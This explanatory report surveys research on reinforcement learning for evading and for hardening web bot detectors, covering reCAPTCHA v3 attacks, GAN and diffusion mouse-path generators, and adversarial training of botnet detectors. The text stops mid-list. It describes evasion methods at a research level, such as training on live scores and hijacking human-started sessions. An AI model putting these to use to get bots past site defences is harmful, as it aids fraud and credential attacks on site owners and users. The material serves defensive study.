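# Reinforcement learning on both sides of web bot detection

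## How do websites tell bots from people, and where does reinforcement learning come in?

Web bots are programs that load pages, follow links and fill in forms automatically. Web bot detection is the task of judging whether a visitor to a website is a bot or a person. Sites run detectors to keep out unwelcome bots, and the bots' operators respond by making them look more like people. For most of the field's history, engineers on both sides did this work by hand. Since at least 2019, researchers have also used reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. Some have trained bots on a detector's reactions, while others have trained detectors to decide when to keep watching a visitor, demand a test or refuse service.

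### Wanted and unwanted bots

Bots make up 30% to 50% of web traffic, according to industry figures that Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) cite in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*. Much of this traffic is useful to the sites it reaches. Search engines send crawlers (bots that collect pages) to index a shop's catalogue, and a shop that blocked them would drop out of the search results. Monitoring services send bots to check that a site is up.

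Other bots try stolen passwords on login pages, test credit card numbers, buy up tickets for resale, or load adverts so that a publisher can bill for views no person made. Many crawlers do no deliberate harm, but they fetch the same pages several times a day at the site's expense. A site owner may well want to refuse a crawler that gathers training text for an AI company and still admit an AI agent running an errand for a customer. So the owner often has to work out which bot is visiting, as well as whether the visitor is a bot.

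The oldest tool for this is robots.txt, a file in which a site lists the pages crawlers should leave alone, but compliance is voluntary. A site can also filter on the user-agent string, the name a browser or bot gives itself, but a bot's operator can change that name at will. Detectors therefore look for evidence that is harder to fake.

### Four kinds of evidence

Some of the evidence comes from the network connection. Before a browser and a site exchange encrypted data, the browser sends an unencrypted greeting that lists the encryption methods it supports. The content and order of that list depend on the software that wrote it, so a site can check whether the greeting matches the browser a visitor claims to use. Jarad and Bıçakcı (2026), in *When Handshakes Tell the Truth*, give the example of a visitor that claims to be Chrome on an iPhone but whose greeting matches a different software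 library. This check works well against simple scripts but fails against a bot that drives a real copy of Chrome, because Chrome itself sends the greeting. Internet addresses are even weaker evidence, since bots rotate them and share networks with real users.

The browser fingerprint, the set of technical properties that a page's code can read from a browser, allows similar cross-checks. In *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024) bought traffic from 20 services that sell fake visits and sent it to a site they had built. Visitors claiming to be iPhones reported 83 different screen resolutions, although iPhones have only 12. One service promised European visitors. More than 99% of its requests came from internet addresses in matching time zones, but only 56% of the browsers had their clocks set to match. The team also compared requests that carried the same cookie. These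 should come from the same device, so a change of processor type between them suggests tampering. This check is an example of stateful detection, which judges a request using earlier ones linked to it.

Automation software such as Selenium, which developers use to operate a browser from a script, leaves recognisable strings in the browser's JavaScript variables unless someone removes them. Finding one of these strings is almost conclusive evidence of a bot, but lists of them go out of date with each new version of the tools, and a bot that operates an ordinary browser leaves none.

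Websites also look at behaviour, including mouse movement, typing, scrolling, and the order and timing of page visits. Unlike a person, a crude bot moves the pointer in a perfectly straight line from one link to the next and clicks without a pause. Sites can also set honeypots, such as a link hidden by giving it the same colour as the background. A visitor who follows it is probably reading the page's code rather than looking at the screen. Behavioural detection has worked well in the laboratory, but Jarad and Bıçakcı found no documented test of mouse or keystroke detectors on bot traffic from the open web. Researchers had nearly always tested them on bots they had built or configured themselves.

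### What a site can do about a suspect

The simplest response is to let the visitor in. A site can also score the visitor and decide later. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes how Cloudflare, whose servers sit between many websites and their visitors, combines known fingerprints, JavaScript checks and machine-learning models into a score for how likely a request is to be automated. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, released in late 2018, also returns a score without interrupting the visitor.

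A more intrusive method is to give visitors a challenge, usually a CAPTCHA, which is a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. The search engine AltaVista deployed the first practical version in 1997, asking visitors to read distorted text. By 2014, according to *Gotta CAPTCHA 'Em All* (Guerar, Verderame and colleagues, 2021), Google was reporting that software could read the hardest variants with 99.8% accuracy, and the company moved to behavioural analysis. Bot operators can also pay people to solve the puzzles.

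A gentler response is to slow the visitor down by limiting its rate of requests or requiring proof of work, in which the visitor's computer must finish a calculation before the page loads. The computation is trivial for someone reading one article but adds up for a crawler fetching a million. Finally, the site can block the visitor or serve it a different page.

The bot's operator can also learn from most of these responses. A block shows that a disguise failed, and a normal page suggests that it worked. The rest of the subject depends on the operator getting this information. In this report, "verdict" means whatever a visitor can observe of the detector's judgement, whether a score, a challenge, a block or the page itself.

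### Why a good detector can still flag thousands of people

Three numbers describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of bots it catches. The false positive rate is the share of people it wrongly flags as bots. Precision is the share of flagged visitors that are bots, and it depends on how common bots are among all visitors.

Suppose a site receives 1,000,000 sessions, of which 2% come from evasive bots. Its detector has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%.

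| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 19,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| People | 9,800 | 970,200 | 980,000 |

Precision is 19,000 out of 28,800, or 66%. About one in three flagged visitors is a person, even though the detector wrongly flags only one person in a hundred, because people outnumber bots 49 to 1. Accuracy would hide this problem, since a detector that labeled every visitor human would be right 98% of the time here and catch no bots.

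Real false positive rates vary widely. Venugopalan and colleagues tried their consistency rules on 2,206 requests from students at their university and wrongly flagged about 3.2%. At that rate the imaginary site would flag about 31,000 people, and precision would fall to 38%. DataDome, a commercial detector in the same study, advertises a false positive rate of 0.01%, which would mean flagging 98 people. But it caught only 55% of the bot requests that the researchers had bought, so its evasion rate, the share of bot traffic that passes for human, was about 45%. A vendor can always reduce false positives by letting more bots through, so either rate is hard to interpret without the other.

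### Bots and detectors built by hand

Before anyone trained a bot on a detector's verdicts, researchers built bots that imitated people directly. In *Evasive Bots Masquerading as Human Beings on the Web*, Jin, Offutt and Zheng recorded 35 people using Gmail, Facebook, Twitter, Google News and Blogger. Their software fitted seven standard probability distributions to the gaps between clicks and between keystrokes, and kept the closest match. The bot drew its own delays from that distribution, and the software fitted the distributions again as new recordings came in.

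The imitation worked better for timing than for movement. People were very consistent in the angles at which they moved the mouse, so a detector could set a strict limit, and none of the seven distributions stayed within it reliably across the five sites. The bot came close on Facebook and Blogger. Jin and colleagues argued that a bot this similar to people would escape any existing behavioural detector, but they measured similarity and did not run the bot against a deployed detector. It did pass some yes-or-no checks on their own test site, such as whether the mouse moved at all. The bot also learned only from people, so it had no way to change its behaviour in response to being caught.

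In 2019, Iliou, Kostoulas and colleagues pointed out in *Towards a framework for detecting advanced Web bots* that most detection studies treated all bots as one group. Simple bots far outnumber advanced ones, so a detector can score very well overall while missing nearly every bot that tries to hide. Using a year of logs from a public web server, they tested detection of the two kinds separately. They classified a bot as simple if it identified itself as a bot in the user-agent string, and as advanced if it had an ordinary browser's user-agent string but came from an IP address that an outside honeypot network had recorded as malicious.

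The detector averaged the outputs of four standard classifiers, which used 23 features of the logs, such as browsing speed and the share of requests for images. One measure of its performance is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen bot gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen person. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The detector's AUC was 1.00 on simple bots and 0.64 on advanced ones.

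At a strict setting, it caught 18 of 123 advanced bot sessions and flagged 417 of 6,195 human ones. The paper gives the false positive rate at this setting as 1%, but these counts give 6.7%. Advanced bots made up about 2% of the test sessions, as in the worked example above, and precision was 4%. Labeling errors may explain some of the shortfall, since "human" here meant any session that neither check had caught, and a few of those visitors were probably bots. But the gap between 1.00 and 0.64 is too wide for a few bad labels to explain.

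Two years later the same group added mouse movements. *Detection of Advanced Web Bots* (Iliou, Kostoulas and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector with two classifiers. One analyses the server logs, and the other, a neural network of the kind used for images, analyses a picture of the pointer's path on each page. Each gives a score from 0 (human) to 1 (bot). If the mouse score is at least 0.7 or at most 0.3, the system uses only that score. Otherwise it averages the two.

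The advanced bots in this study followed hand-written rules. They preferred links on the topic they were already reading, and moved the pointer along lines of text as some readers do. The log classifier labelled 26 of 30 test sessions correctly against these bots, the mouse classifier 28, and the combination all 30. Treating a visitor as a bot whenever either classifier flagged them gave only 27 correct results, fewer than the mouse classifier alone, because the false alarms from both classifiers added up.

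A perfect score on 30 sessions is weak evidence, because only 15 of the sessions were human and all 15 came from the researchers themselves. With no errors in 15 human sessions, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 18% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). A second round with 28 other people also gave high accuracy. These visitors behaved in more varied ways than the researchers had, which made the bots easier to spot because the bots mostly resembled one another.

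Any bot with hand-picked rules has this weakness. Iliou and colleagues concluded that good evasive behaviour is hard to write by hand, and said their next step would be a bot that changes its behaviour depending on whether the detector has caught it.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is a natural way to build such a bot. Most detectors come from supervised learning, in which a program studies examples labelled "bot" or "human". In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns without labelled answers, by trying actions and receiving a reward, a number that measures how well it did.

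The state is the situation at a given moment. The agent takes an action, the state changes, and a reward may follow. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a single visit to a website. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions, usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action. Training adjusts the network to raise the average total reward per episode. The total matters because rewards often come late. For example, a site may block a visitor on the twelfth page because of a mistake on the third.

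A policy gradient method makes the adjustment directly. It runs many episodes, then raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than usual and lowers the probability of the others. In symbols, the method moves the network's parameters θ in the direction

average of [ ∇ log π(a | h) × A ]

where π(a | h) is the probability of action a given what the agent has observed so far, h, and A, the advantage, is the reward that followed minus the reward the agent would normally expect from there.

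In a toy example with invented numbers, a bot pauses before clicking with probability 0.5. It passes the detector 60% of the time when it pauses and 20% when it does not. Passing earns a reward of 1, so the average reward is 0.4, and the advantage is +0.2 for pausing and −0.2 for rushing. If a single parameter controls the choice through the usual S-shaped logistic curve, one update with a step size of 1 raises the probability of pausing from 0.5 to about 0.525. The bot needs many tries, with a pass-or-fail result after each, but it does not need to know why pauses help.

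Large steps are risky because the agent collected its data under the old policy, and those data are a poor guide to a very different one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm, limits the step by comparing each action's new probability with its old one and giving no further credit once the ratio leaves a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. In the toy case, one batch of data could raise the probability of pausing to 0.6, and raising it further would earn no more credit until the bot had collected new episodes.

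In bot detection, however, neither side can see everything that matters. Such a problem is formally called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *CaptchaMind* (2026), a study that trains programs to solve CAPTCHAs, fully defines one. The agent observes the current image, the instructions and its own past actions. It can click, drag, type or draw a box. The puzzle then moves to a new state, and at the end the agent receives 1 for success and 0 for failure.

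For a bot facing a detector, the hidden part of the state includes the detector's features, its thresholds and any evidence of automation it has already accumulated. The bot's actions are movements, delays and page choices, and its reward depends on the detector's decision. The 2019 paper *Hacking Google reCAPTCHA v3 using Reinforcement Learning* treated the problem as finding a path for the mouse across a grid.

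For the detector, the hidden fact is whether the visitor is a person. Its actions are the responses described above, plus waiting to gather more evidence. In the worked example, a visitor starts with a 2% chance of being a bot, and a flag raises that to 66%. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also flags the visitor, the chance rises to 99.5%. Requiring both flags would cut the number of people wrongly flagged from 9,800 to 98, and the detector would still catch 18,050 of the 20,000 bots. Real checks are not independent, though, since someone whose privacy software trips one is likely to trip the next. Waiting also gives a bot time to test many passwords. The detector therefore has to choose when to stop watching and act, and reinforcement learning is designed for sequential choices of this kind.

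Bots get better feedback than detectors. A bot usually gets a result within seconds, because it either receives the page or doesn't. A detector that lets a bot through may never receive any sign of the error, and a person it wrongly blocks may leave without complaining. The detector's designers therefore have to estimate its reward from labels they cannot fully trust, or train it in a simulation where they know which visitors are bots.

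Standard reinforcement learning also assumes that the rules of the environment stay the same while the agent learns. This is true of a detector that nobody updates, but if its owners retrain it every week, a pause that the bot was rewarded for may get it blocked after the next update.

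## How can a bot learn to look human from a detector's verdicts?

Before training a bot against a detector, the operator has to decide what the bot may change, what counts as success and how many visits to use for training.

### The bot's decision problem

During a visit, the bot usually sees a page, a challenge or a block, but no score. With reCAPTCHA v3, Google sends the score to the website's server, not to the visitor. Stanislowski, in *Assessing Flaws in CAPTCHA Security through Progress in AI*, lists four possible scores: 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. Suppose a site blocks everyone who scores below 0.5, the default threshold. A bot that improves from 0.1 to 0.3 is still blocked, so its trainer can reward the improvement only if they can read the score.

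Stanislowski also divides the detector's evidence into static and dynamic features. Static features, such as cookies and the IP address, are set before the visit begins, while dynamic features come from the visitor's behaviour. The bots in the two reCAPTCHA studies below learned to control only dynamic features. If a detector's verdict depends mainly on static features, such a bot can learn little that would change it.

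The reward cannot depend on evasion alone, because a bot that loads one page and leaves will rarely be caught and will achieve nothing. One simple choice is to train the policy to maximise

average of [ S − c × n ]

where S is 1 if the bot finishes its task without a block and 0 otherwise, n is the number of steps it took, and c is the cost of a step. The cost matters because looking human is slow. A careful bot that passes 95% of the time at one visit a minute completes 57 visits an hour. A clumsy one that passes 40% of the time at ten visits a minute completes 240. The operator has reason to prefer the careful bot only if a block costs something, such as an account or an IP address that the site will no longer accept.

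Training against a live product is hard because every trial is a real visit. When Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) tested commercial detectors in *Broken Gates*, they ran into rate limits and scoring that adapted during the tests, and they had to pay for the AI models that drove their bots. They made 20 attempts with each combination of bot and detector, far fewer than the hundreds common in tests on stored puzzles. Training can also change the verdicts themselves. According to Stanislowski, frequent or repetitive requests lower the reCAPTCHA v3 score, so a bot that trains too fast may get low scores whatever it does.

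### A single update, step by step

Suppose a bot chooses between slow and fast browsing. Its policy has one adjustable number, the preference θ, and it browses slowly with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). At the start θ is 0, so the probability is 0.5. On its first visit the bot browses slowly, passes, and receives a reward of 1. REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, then changes θ by

step size × reward × ∇ log π(slow) = 0.4 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2

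The preference rises from 0 to 0.2, and the probability of slow browsing rises to about 0.55.

If the bot had browsed fast and been blocked, the reward would have been 0 and θ would not have changed. This basic version learns only from rewarded visits because it uses the raw reward instead of comparing it with an expected reward. If the bot had browsed fast and passed by luck, θ would have moved to −0.2 and the probability of slow browsing would have dropped to 0.45. Later visits would then have had to correct this shift toward fast browsing.

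If slow browsing always passes and fast browsing never does, the bot needs 25 successful slow visits before it chooses slow browsing 90% of the time. Including the fast visits that end in a block, this takes about 33 visits on average. But this bot is learning only one yes-or-no choice from a perfectly reliable verdict. A real policy may make hundreds of choices before it gets a verdict, and that verdict may be noisy. Stanislowski reports that source code recovered from reCAPTCHA v2 pointed to random variation in the score. The more random the score, the more visits the bot needs to tell a good choice from a lucky one.

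### Moving a mouse across a grid

In 2019, when reCAPTCHA v3 was a few months old, Akrout, Feriani and Akrout reported what they believed was the first use of reinforcement learning against it. *Hacking Google reCAPTCHA v3 using Reinforcement Learning* treats the web page as a grid. The state is the pointer's position, and the four actions move it up, down, left or right by a fixed number of pixels. Each episode began at a random point near one of the page's top corners and ended when the pointer reached the reCAPTCHA button or the step limit, which was twice the grid's diagonal. On a 100 by 100 grid, the limit is about 283 steps, and the longest direct route takes about 200.

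The researchers used REINFORCE to train a small neural network to choose the moves. Each step of delay reduced the value of a reward by 1%, which made short routes worth more than long ones. A reward of 1 that arrived after 200 steps counted for only 0.13 at the start.

The researchers then ran the trained agent 1,000 times against reCAPTCHA and counted a run as a success if it scored 0.9. On the 100 by 100 grid, 97.4% of runs succeeded. A 1,000 by 1,000 grid has a million positions instead of 10,000, which was too many for their method to train on, so they divided it into 100 by 100 squares and sent the same agent through the squares on the diagonal, one after another. With this approach, 96.7% of runs succeeded.

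The agent did worse with larger steps. With a cell size of 10 pixels, reCAPTCHA classified it as a bot in more than 20% of runs. Akrout and colleagues suggested that jumps this large look unlike human movement. This comparison is the study's best evidence that mouse movement affected the score, because they varied only the cell size.

With 1,000 runs, the sampling error on 97.4% is only about one percentage point, but it is less clear what the figure measures. The researchers did not compare their agent with a pointer moving in a straight line or at random, or with a person using the same browser, so nobody can tell how much of the success came from learning. It is also unclear whether the live score was used in training. The paper's summary describes an agent that learns to get a high score, but its account of the experiments describes training on a grid and then "simply" applying the finished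 policy to reCAPTCHA. If the agent was rewarded only for reaching the button, it learned a short path across a grid, and the high scores had some other cause.

Some of the researchers' other observations suggest what that cause might be. When a person used a browser controlled by Selenium, the score was always low, however human the movements were. Connecting through the anonymity network Tor gave scores of about 0.3. A browser connected to a Google account scored higher than one that was not, although the main experiments did not use an account.

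The agent also faced reCAPTCHA on only one page, and Akrout and colleagues left tests across several pages for later work. When Google launched v3, its product manager advised sites to install it on several pages so it could spot patterns across them (Liu (2018), in *Introducing reCAPTCHA v3*). A policy that takes similar routes to a button on every page might be much easier to spot on the tenth page than on the first.

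Later evidence also suggests that mouse movement was not the main factor. Ousat and colleagues tested reCAPTCHA v3 on web pages that they had kept online for more than eight months. In one comparison, they changed only the browser and kept the bot and its mouse movement the same. In three set-ups with little or no real history, reCAPTCHA admitted the bot in none of 20 attempts. When the browser and its account had a long record of ordinary use, it admitted the bot in at least 18 of 20. The bot had no training in human-like movement. The browser's history decided the outcome in this test, though movement may still affect the score in other cases. Google has since moved reCAPTCHA into Google Cloud Fraud Defense, so the 97.4% is best read as a result about one product in early 2019.

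### Training on the live score

In *Captcha me if you can*, Tsingenopoulos, Preuveneers and colleagues (2022) trained a bot using reCAPTCHA v3's score as the reward, treating the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Ousat and colleagues say the training took months of real interaction.

Stanislowski describes three agents of increasing ability. Piecewise moved the mouse in straight segments. Bezier could move it along curves and control its delays. Abstract could do all of this and also type and scroll. The researchers used three websites in turn. They built Website A themselves and trained the two simpler agents on it. They tested Bezier and trained Abstract on Website B, which received hundreds of requests a day from real users and gave the researchers access to its scores. Website C was larger, with thousands of requests a day, and already used reCAPTCHA v3.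 There the researchers could see only whether the site blocked the bot, as an outsider would.

On Website B, Abstract's average score rose from about 0.45 to about 0.65 during training. For part of that time, it scored below a simple scripted bot that learned nothing and averaged above 0.5. Bezier, which was no longer learning, started well and then declined, perhaps because reCAPTCHA had begun to recognise its repeated movements. Comparing the two does not show whether a bot must keep learning to keep its score, because Abstract could also type and scroll, and Bezier could not.

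The researchers measured the evasion rate on Website C separately for sessions that began with a high score, because their static features looked human, and sessions that began with a low score.

| Session began with | Scripted bot | Trained bot (Abstract) |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 84.3% | 99.6% |
| Low score | 20.8% | 70.1% |

Training raised the evasion rate by 49 percentage points when the bot began under suspicion and by 15 when it did not. But a scripted bot that did not begin under suspicion still passed more often than a trained bot that did. The 99.6% evasion rate therefore overstates what learning achieved, since a bot with no training reached 84.3% under the same conditions. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *DMTG*, draw a similar lesson from the study, that a bot is extremely hard to detect when it takes over a browsing session that a person began.

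The low-start result is stronger evidence for learning than anything in the 2019 study, because it comes with a baseline. It also shows that the behaviour carried over between websites, since Abstract trained on one where its makers could read the score and then evaded detection on another where the score was hidden from them. An attacker might therefore not need the target's scores if they can read those of another site that uses the same detector. Stanislowski adds that Sateur and colleagues (2025) later showed that a similar approach could work against Turnstile, Cloudflare's alternative to reCAPTCHA.

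Tsingenopoulos and colleagues reported the weakness to Google, which marked it as intended behaviour and would not fix it. Stanislowski thinks this was probably because Google designed reCAPTCHA to adapt to such threats over time. If so, the 2022 evasion rates may no longer hold, and the agent would need retraining.

### Copying people instead

A bot can also learn from recordings of people, without consulting the website's detector. The crudest method is to replay a recorded session. *Machine Learning-Based Defences Against Advanced 'Session-Replay' Web Bots*, a thesis from York University in Canada, describes such a bot and proposes randomly changing the web page as one defence. If the layout changes between visits, a recorded click lands where the button used to be.

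A detector can also recognize a replay from the events around the mouse path. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) describes tests of bots at five levels of disguise. Bots at the highest level replayed real human mouse paths with human timing. The detector caught every bot at every level, across 524 sessions. Even when the path was human, the automation software issued the final click as a direct command, with no mouse movement leading up to it. The tests covered only this kind of browser automation, not bots that send their input in other ways.

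A generative adversarial network (GAN) produces new examples instead of repeating old ones. Its two neural networks improve by training against each other. The generator produces fakes, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real examples. The discriminator is a kind of detector, but the bot's operator owns it and can query it millions of times without visiting the website. The method works only if fakes that fool the discriminator also fool the website's detector.

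In *Web Bot Detection Evasion Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021), Iliou, Kostoulas and colleagues tested whether a bot could evade detection by using a GAN to imitate human mouse movements. They turned people's mouse movements on each page into a small picture, in which each pixel's value showed how long the pointer stayed there, and trained the GAN to draw similar pictures. They assumed that the website knew about the method, so they trained its detector on human pictures and on fakes made by the website's own GAN. That GAN had the same design and settings as the bot's and differed only in having learned from different people.

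The detector caught 99.9% of the fakes from its own GAN but only 45.2% of those from the bot's GAN. The second figure is an average over six ways of dividing up the people, with individual results ranging from 13.9% to 69.3%. When the team repeated the experiment with digits that people had drawn on phone screens, the detection rate fell much less, from 99.5% to 93.7%.

Iliou and colleagues attribute the difference to the task, because people vary more in how they move a mouse around a web page than in how they draw a 7. The amount of data may also have mattered. Each group of people supplied about 8,000 pictures of digits but only 367 to 561 pictures of mouse movements. With so few mouse pictures, the detector may have learned the quirks of one GAN rather than what fakes have in common. If so, a website with many visitors could do better than 45.2%.

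A bot also couldn't use the pictures directly to move a mouse, because they show where the pointer went and how long it stayed, but not the order in which it visited each point. The bot would have to turn each picture back into a movement, and generate several until one suited the task. The GAN tended to draw simple paths, which might not suit a complicated task. The researchers tested the pictures but did not test a bot that used them to browse.

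DMTG, the 2024 system from Liu, Cui and colleagues, generates the pointer's path directly with a diffusion model, a network that starts with random noise and removes it in small steps. The noise is a set of points scattered around the midpoint between the pointer's start and its target. If the process ran to the end, the points would settle into straight lines, which would look robotic, so DMTG stops partway, and a complexity setting controls where. Its inputs are the start and end points, the noise, the complexity setting and the number of points in the path, with no verdict from any detector.

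The training data came from mouse recordings of 120 people and from pointer traces in a public collection of annotated images. Liu and colleagues built their own detectors and found that their average accuracy was 4.75% to 9.73% lower against DMTG than against other generators, a modest advantage for DMTG. They also tried DMTG on commercial CAPTCHAs but did not publish detailed results, citing copyright and proprietary restrictions, so its performance on real websites is unknown.

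### Realistic browsing without a detector

Some researchers want human-like bots for quite different reasons. To study encrypted network traffic, they need large collections of sample traffic, and they usually produce these with automated browsers. Griessel, Stephan and colleagues (2023), in *RLBrowse*, found that such traffic differs noticeably from what people generate. They trained an agent to operate the mouse like an ordinary user, while scripts handled the typing. The agent observes the pointer's position, its speed and its target, and chooses its next speed and direction. At each step its reward is

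R = −α × (distance moved) − β × t

where t is the number of steps so far and α and β are fixed weights. The agent loses reward for every pixel it travels and for every moment it takes, so the best path is short and quick. Nothing in the formula rewards it for resembling a person, and no detector is involved.

Even so, the traffic was more realistic. Griessel and colleagues compared RLBrowse, Selenium with and without a visible browser window, and ten people, using 1,000 recordings from five websites. RLBrowse was closest to the people on 9 of 13 measures. Its average packet was 542 bytes, compared with 531 for people and 667 for ordinary Selenium. On other measures, such as the distribution of incoming packets, it was further from the people than either version of Selenium was.

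Since the reward had nothing to do with realism, the improvement probably came from making the agent use a mouse and keyboard and wait for each page to load, as a person does. A scripted mouse might have done equally well, but the researchers did not test one. They also measured network traffic rather than detection, so their results do not show whether a website would take the agent for a person.

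### What each method needs when the detector changes

The GAN and DMTG need recordings of people but no access to the website's detector. Their operator can therefore train them without making any suspicious visits, and can try the same mouse paths on many sites. But neither can adapt when a site blocks it. If a site starts checking the order in which visitors open pages, DMTG will keep producing the same kind of mouse path until its operator notices and builds something else.

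A bot that learns from verdicts needs no recordings, but it needs many visits and some result after each one. It may also learn behaviour that no person would show. The agent in the 2019 study could move only horizontally or vertically, yet it received the scores of a trusted human. Such a policy passes because the detector has a weakness, and it may fail as soon as someone fixes it. Unlike a fixed generator, the bot can then resume training and look for another weakness, but it needs a new round of visits to do so.

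Neither reCAPTCHA study tested this directly, because only Google can retrain reCAPTCHA. Iliou's group retrained its own detector in *Web Bot Detection Evasion Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

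## Does retraining the detector stop a bot that learns?

The group first measured how well bots trained by reinforcement learning evaded a behavioural detector. They then retrained the detector on those bots' behaviour and measured how well the same bots still evaded it. Finally, they retrained the bots against the new detector. According to *Web Bot Detection Evasion Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the bots adapted to the retrained detector and could evade detection repeatedly.

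Iliou's doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning Based Detection and Evasion Techniques for Advanced Web Bots* (2022), describes bots that adjust how they browse according to whether the detector has caught them. Behavioural detectors usually work from features of a site's web logs, so a bot can change much of the evidence by browsing differently, without a new browser or IP address.

Iliou concluded that detectors need continuous updating. The experiment only partly supports this, because the bots overcame an update. Updating may still be worthwhile, because the bot's old behaviour works less well until it retrains, and retraining requires more visits, some of which end in a block. The experiment stopped after the bots' second round of training. Another update to the detector might have left the bots fewer weaknesses to find, or it might have started the same cycle again.

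The researchers ran the bots themselves, so they knew which sessions to label "bot" when they retrained the detector. A live site doesn't know this, and the bot sessions it most needs to label are the ones its detector took for human. If the site retrains on the detector's own verdicts, the detector learns that the bot's behaviour is normal. The site first has to discover the bot in some other way, perhaps from a run of stolen accounts or a honeypot.

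### Why catching the old bot is not enough

Suppose a bot can browse in three ways, with these invented evasion rates before and after a site retrains its detector:

| Browsing style | Original detector | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Reads slowly | 90% | 10% |
| Skims | 60% | 60% |
| Searches | 50% | 50% |

A bot trained against the original detector learns to read slowly and passes 90% of the time. The site then retrains its detector on those sessions. The old bot now passes only 10% of the time, but this test overstates the improvement. The new training examples included no skimming or searching, so the detector classifies those visits as it did before. A bot that trains again switches to skimming and passes 60% of the time.

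A study of retraining can therefore measure three things: recovery against the old attack, resistance to an attacker that has trained again, and loss of accuracy on ordinary visitors. Here, retraining lowers the old bot's evasion rate by 80 percentage points, but a bot that trains again still gets through 60% of the time. If 3% of people also read slowly, and the detector treats them as it treats the bot, it now flags 90% of them instead of 10%. On a site with 980,000 human sessions, that is about 23,500 more sessions wrongly flagged.

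Recovery can't stand in for resistance, because a bot that trains again could always have kept its old behaviour. If E(b, d) is the evasion rate of bot b against detector d, then successful training means that

E(new bot, new detector) ≥ E(old bot, new detector).

Replaying the old attack shows only the minimum a retrained bot can achieve. The gap between the bot and the detector depends on what else the bot could do, which the replay doesn't test.

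The inequality assumes that the bot's training succeeds, and retraining the detector can make that much harder. A bot that learns only from rewarded visits needs to get through sometimes. If the new detector stops 99% of its attempts, the bot makes 100 visits on average for each reward, and its operator may run out of accounts or IP addresses before the bot finds even a serious weakness in the detector.

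The GAN experiment by Iliou and colleagues used no reinforcement learning but supports the same conclusion, since its bots could evade detection even when the website knew the attack method.

### Moving from web bots to botnets

Researchers have studied retraining more often in other areas of security. *Bot Vs Bot Evading Machine Learning Malware Detection* (2017) describes an agent that learned which changes to a malicious file would get it past an anti-malware engine. The agent's evasion rates were modest, but the paper suggests adding the files that got through to the engine's training data, correctly labelled, and retraining the engine. This is called adversarial training, and researchers later applied it to detectors of botnets, networks of infected computers under one controller.

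Detecting botnet traffic differs from detecting web bots. A network intrusion detection system watches connections between computers, often as flow records, which summarise each connection's duration and its numbers of bytes and packets. An infected computer doesn't have to move a mouse like a person or choose pages that a reader would choose. It can often disguise a connection by waiting a little longer or sending some meaningless data. A web bot, by contrast, has to finish its task on a site while its browser, network address and behaviour all look plausible together.

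Botnet detectors and web bot detectors may both be learned classifiers, and both face an opponent who can change some of their inputs. The botnet studies therefore help show what retraining does to such a classifier, but their percentages are weak evidence of how often a web bot would get past a website.

### How Apruzzese's agents attacked the detectors

Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Adversarial Learning against Botnet Evasion Attacks*, trained agents to alter flow records from five botnets. At each step, an agent could raise the duration, the bytes sent, the bytes received or the number of packets by one or two units. Its reward depended on the detector's decision about the altered record. The agent stopped when the detector classified the record as harmless or when it ran out of attempts. The researchers updated related values, such as bytes per second,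 to keep each altered record consistent.

They used two learning algorithms that, unlike the policy gradient methods described earlier, estimate the long-term reward of each possible action. Double deep Q-learning uses one neural network to pick the best-looking next action and another to estimate its value, because a single network doing both tends to overestimate the value of the actions it picks. Deep Sarsa learns from the action its policy actually takes next, which makes it more cautious.

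The detectors were either random forests, which combine many decision trees, or Wide and Deep models, a neural-network design from Google. The team trained each type on two traffic datasets, CTU and BOTNET. The table shows the agents' evasion rates before any hardening, with ranges covering the two algorithms.

| Detector and data | First attempt | Up to 5 attempts | Up to 80 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
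| Random forest, CTU | 80–81% | 93% | 98–99% |
| Random forest, BOTNET | 12–15% | 41–58% | 95–96% |
| Wide and Deep, CTU | 20–50% | 25–55% | 91% |
| Wide and Deep, BOTNET | 56–72% | 89–90% | 93–98% |

Earlier attacks by the same group, which raised the same features by fixed amounts, had succeeded only 35% to 40% of the time on average. The agents did much better, but the results in the last column allow many attempts. A botnet's operator often can't see whether a detector has flagged a connection, and repeated failures may expose the infected computer. Apruzzese and colleagues treated one and five attempts as the realistic cases, and used larger numbers to produce training examples for the defence.

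The agents also worked on records rather than live traffic. A real botnet would need modified software to produce the same records, although the researchers argue that short delays and junk data would be easy to add.

### Recovery against attacks that have already happened

To harden the detectors, Apruzzese and colleagues retrained them after adding some of the agents' evasive records to the training data, varying the share from 1% to 100%. In the best cases, adding 1% raised the detection rate on altered records by nearly 25%.

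They tested the hardened detectors against three attacks. The first replayed records that the agents had made within five attempts. The second raised the same four features by hand, in fixed amounts of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 30 units. The third used amounts in between, such as 3.5 and 7.5, to represent an unforeseen attack.

Detectors hardened on the agents' examples always did better against the replayed records than detectors hardened on handmade examples. The handmade examples tended to do better against the handmade attack when the researchers added many of them, because they matched the test exactly. The agents' examples were sometimes more effective against that attack when the researchers added only 1%. A defender may therefore get more from a few examples found by search than from a large set built around one guess about the attacker.

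Apruzzese and colleagues say their hardened detectors resist unforeseen attacks. The test with in-between amounts does check more than whether a detector has memorized particular records, but its attack altered the same features as the others, in the same direction and within the same range. None of the three tests trained a new agent against a hardened detector, so their results, like the 10% in the toy example, show how a detector performs before the attacker responds.

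Rivas, Saika and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Under Fire*, looked at how a defender should use a small amount of new data after an attack. Their attacking agent altered the headers of malicious packets. A defending agent could update the classifier in four ways:

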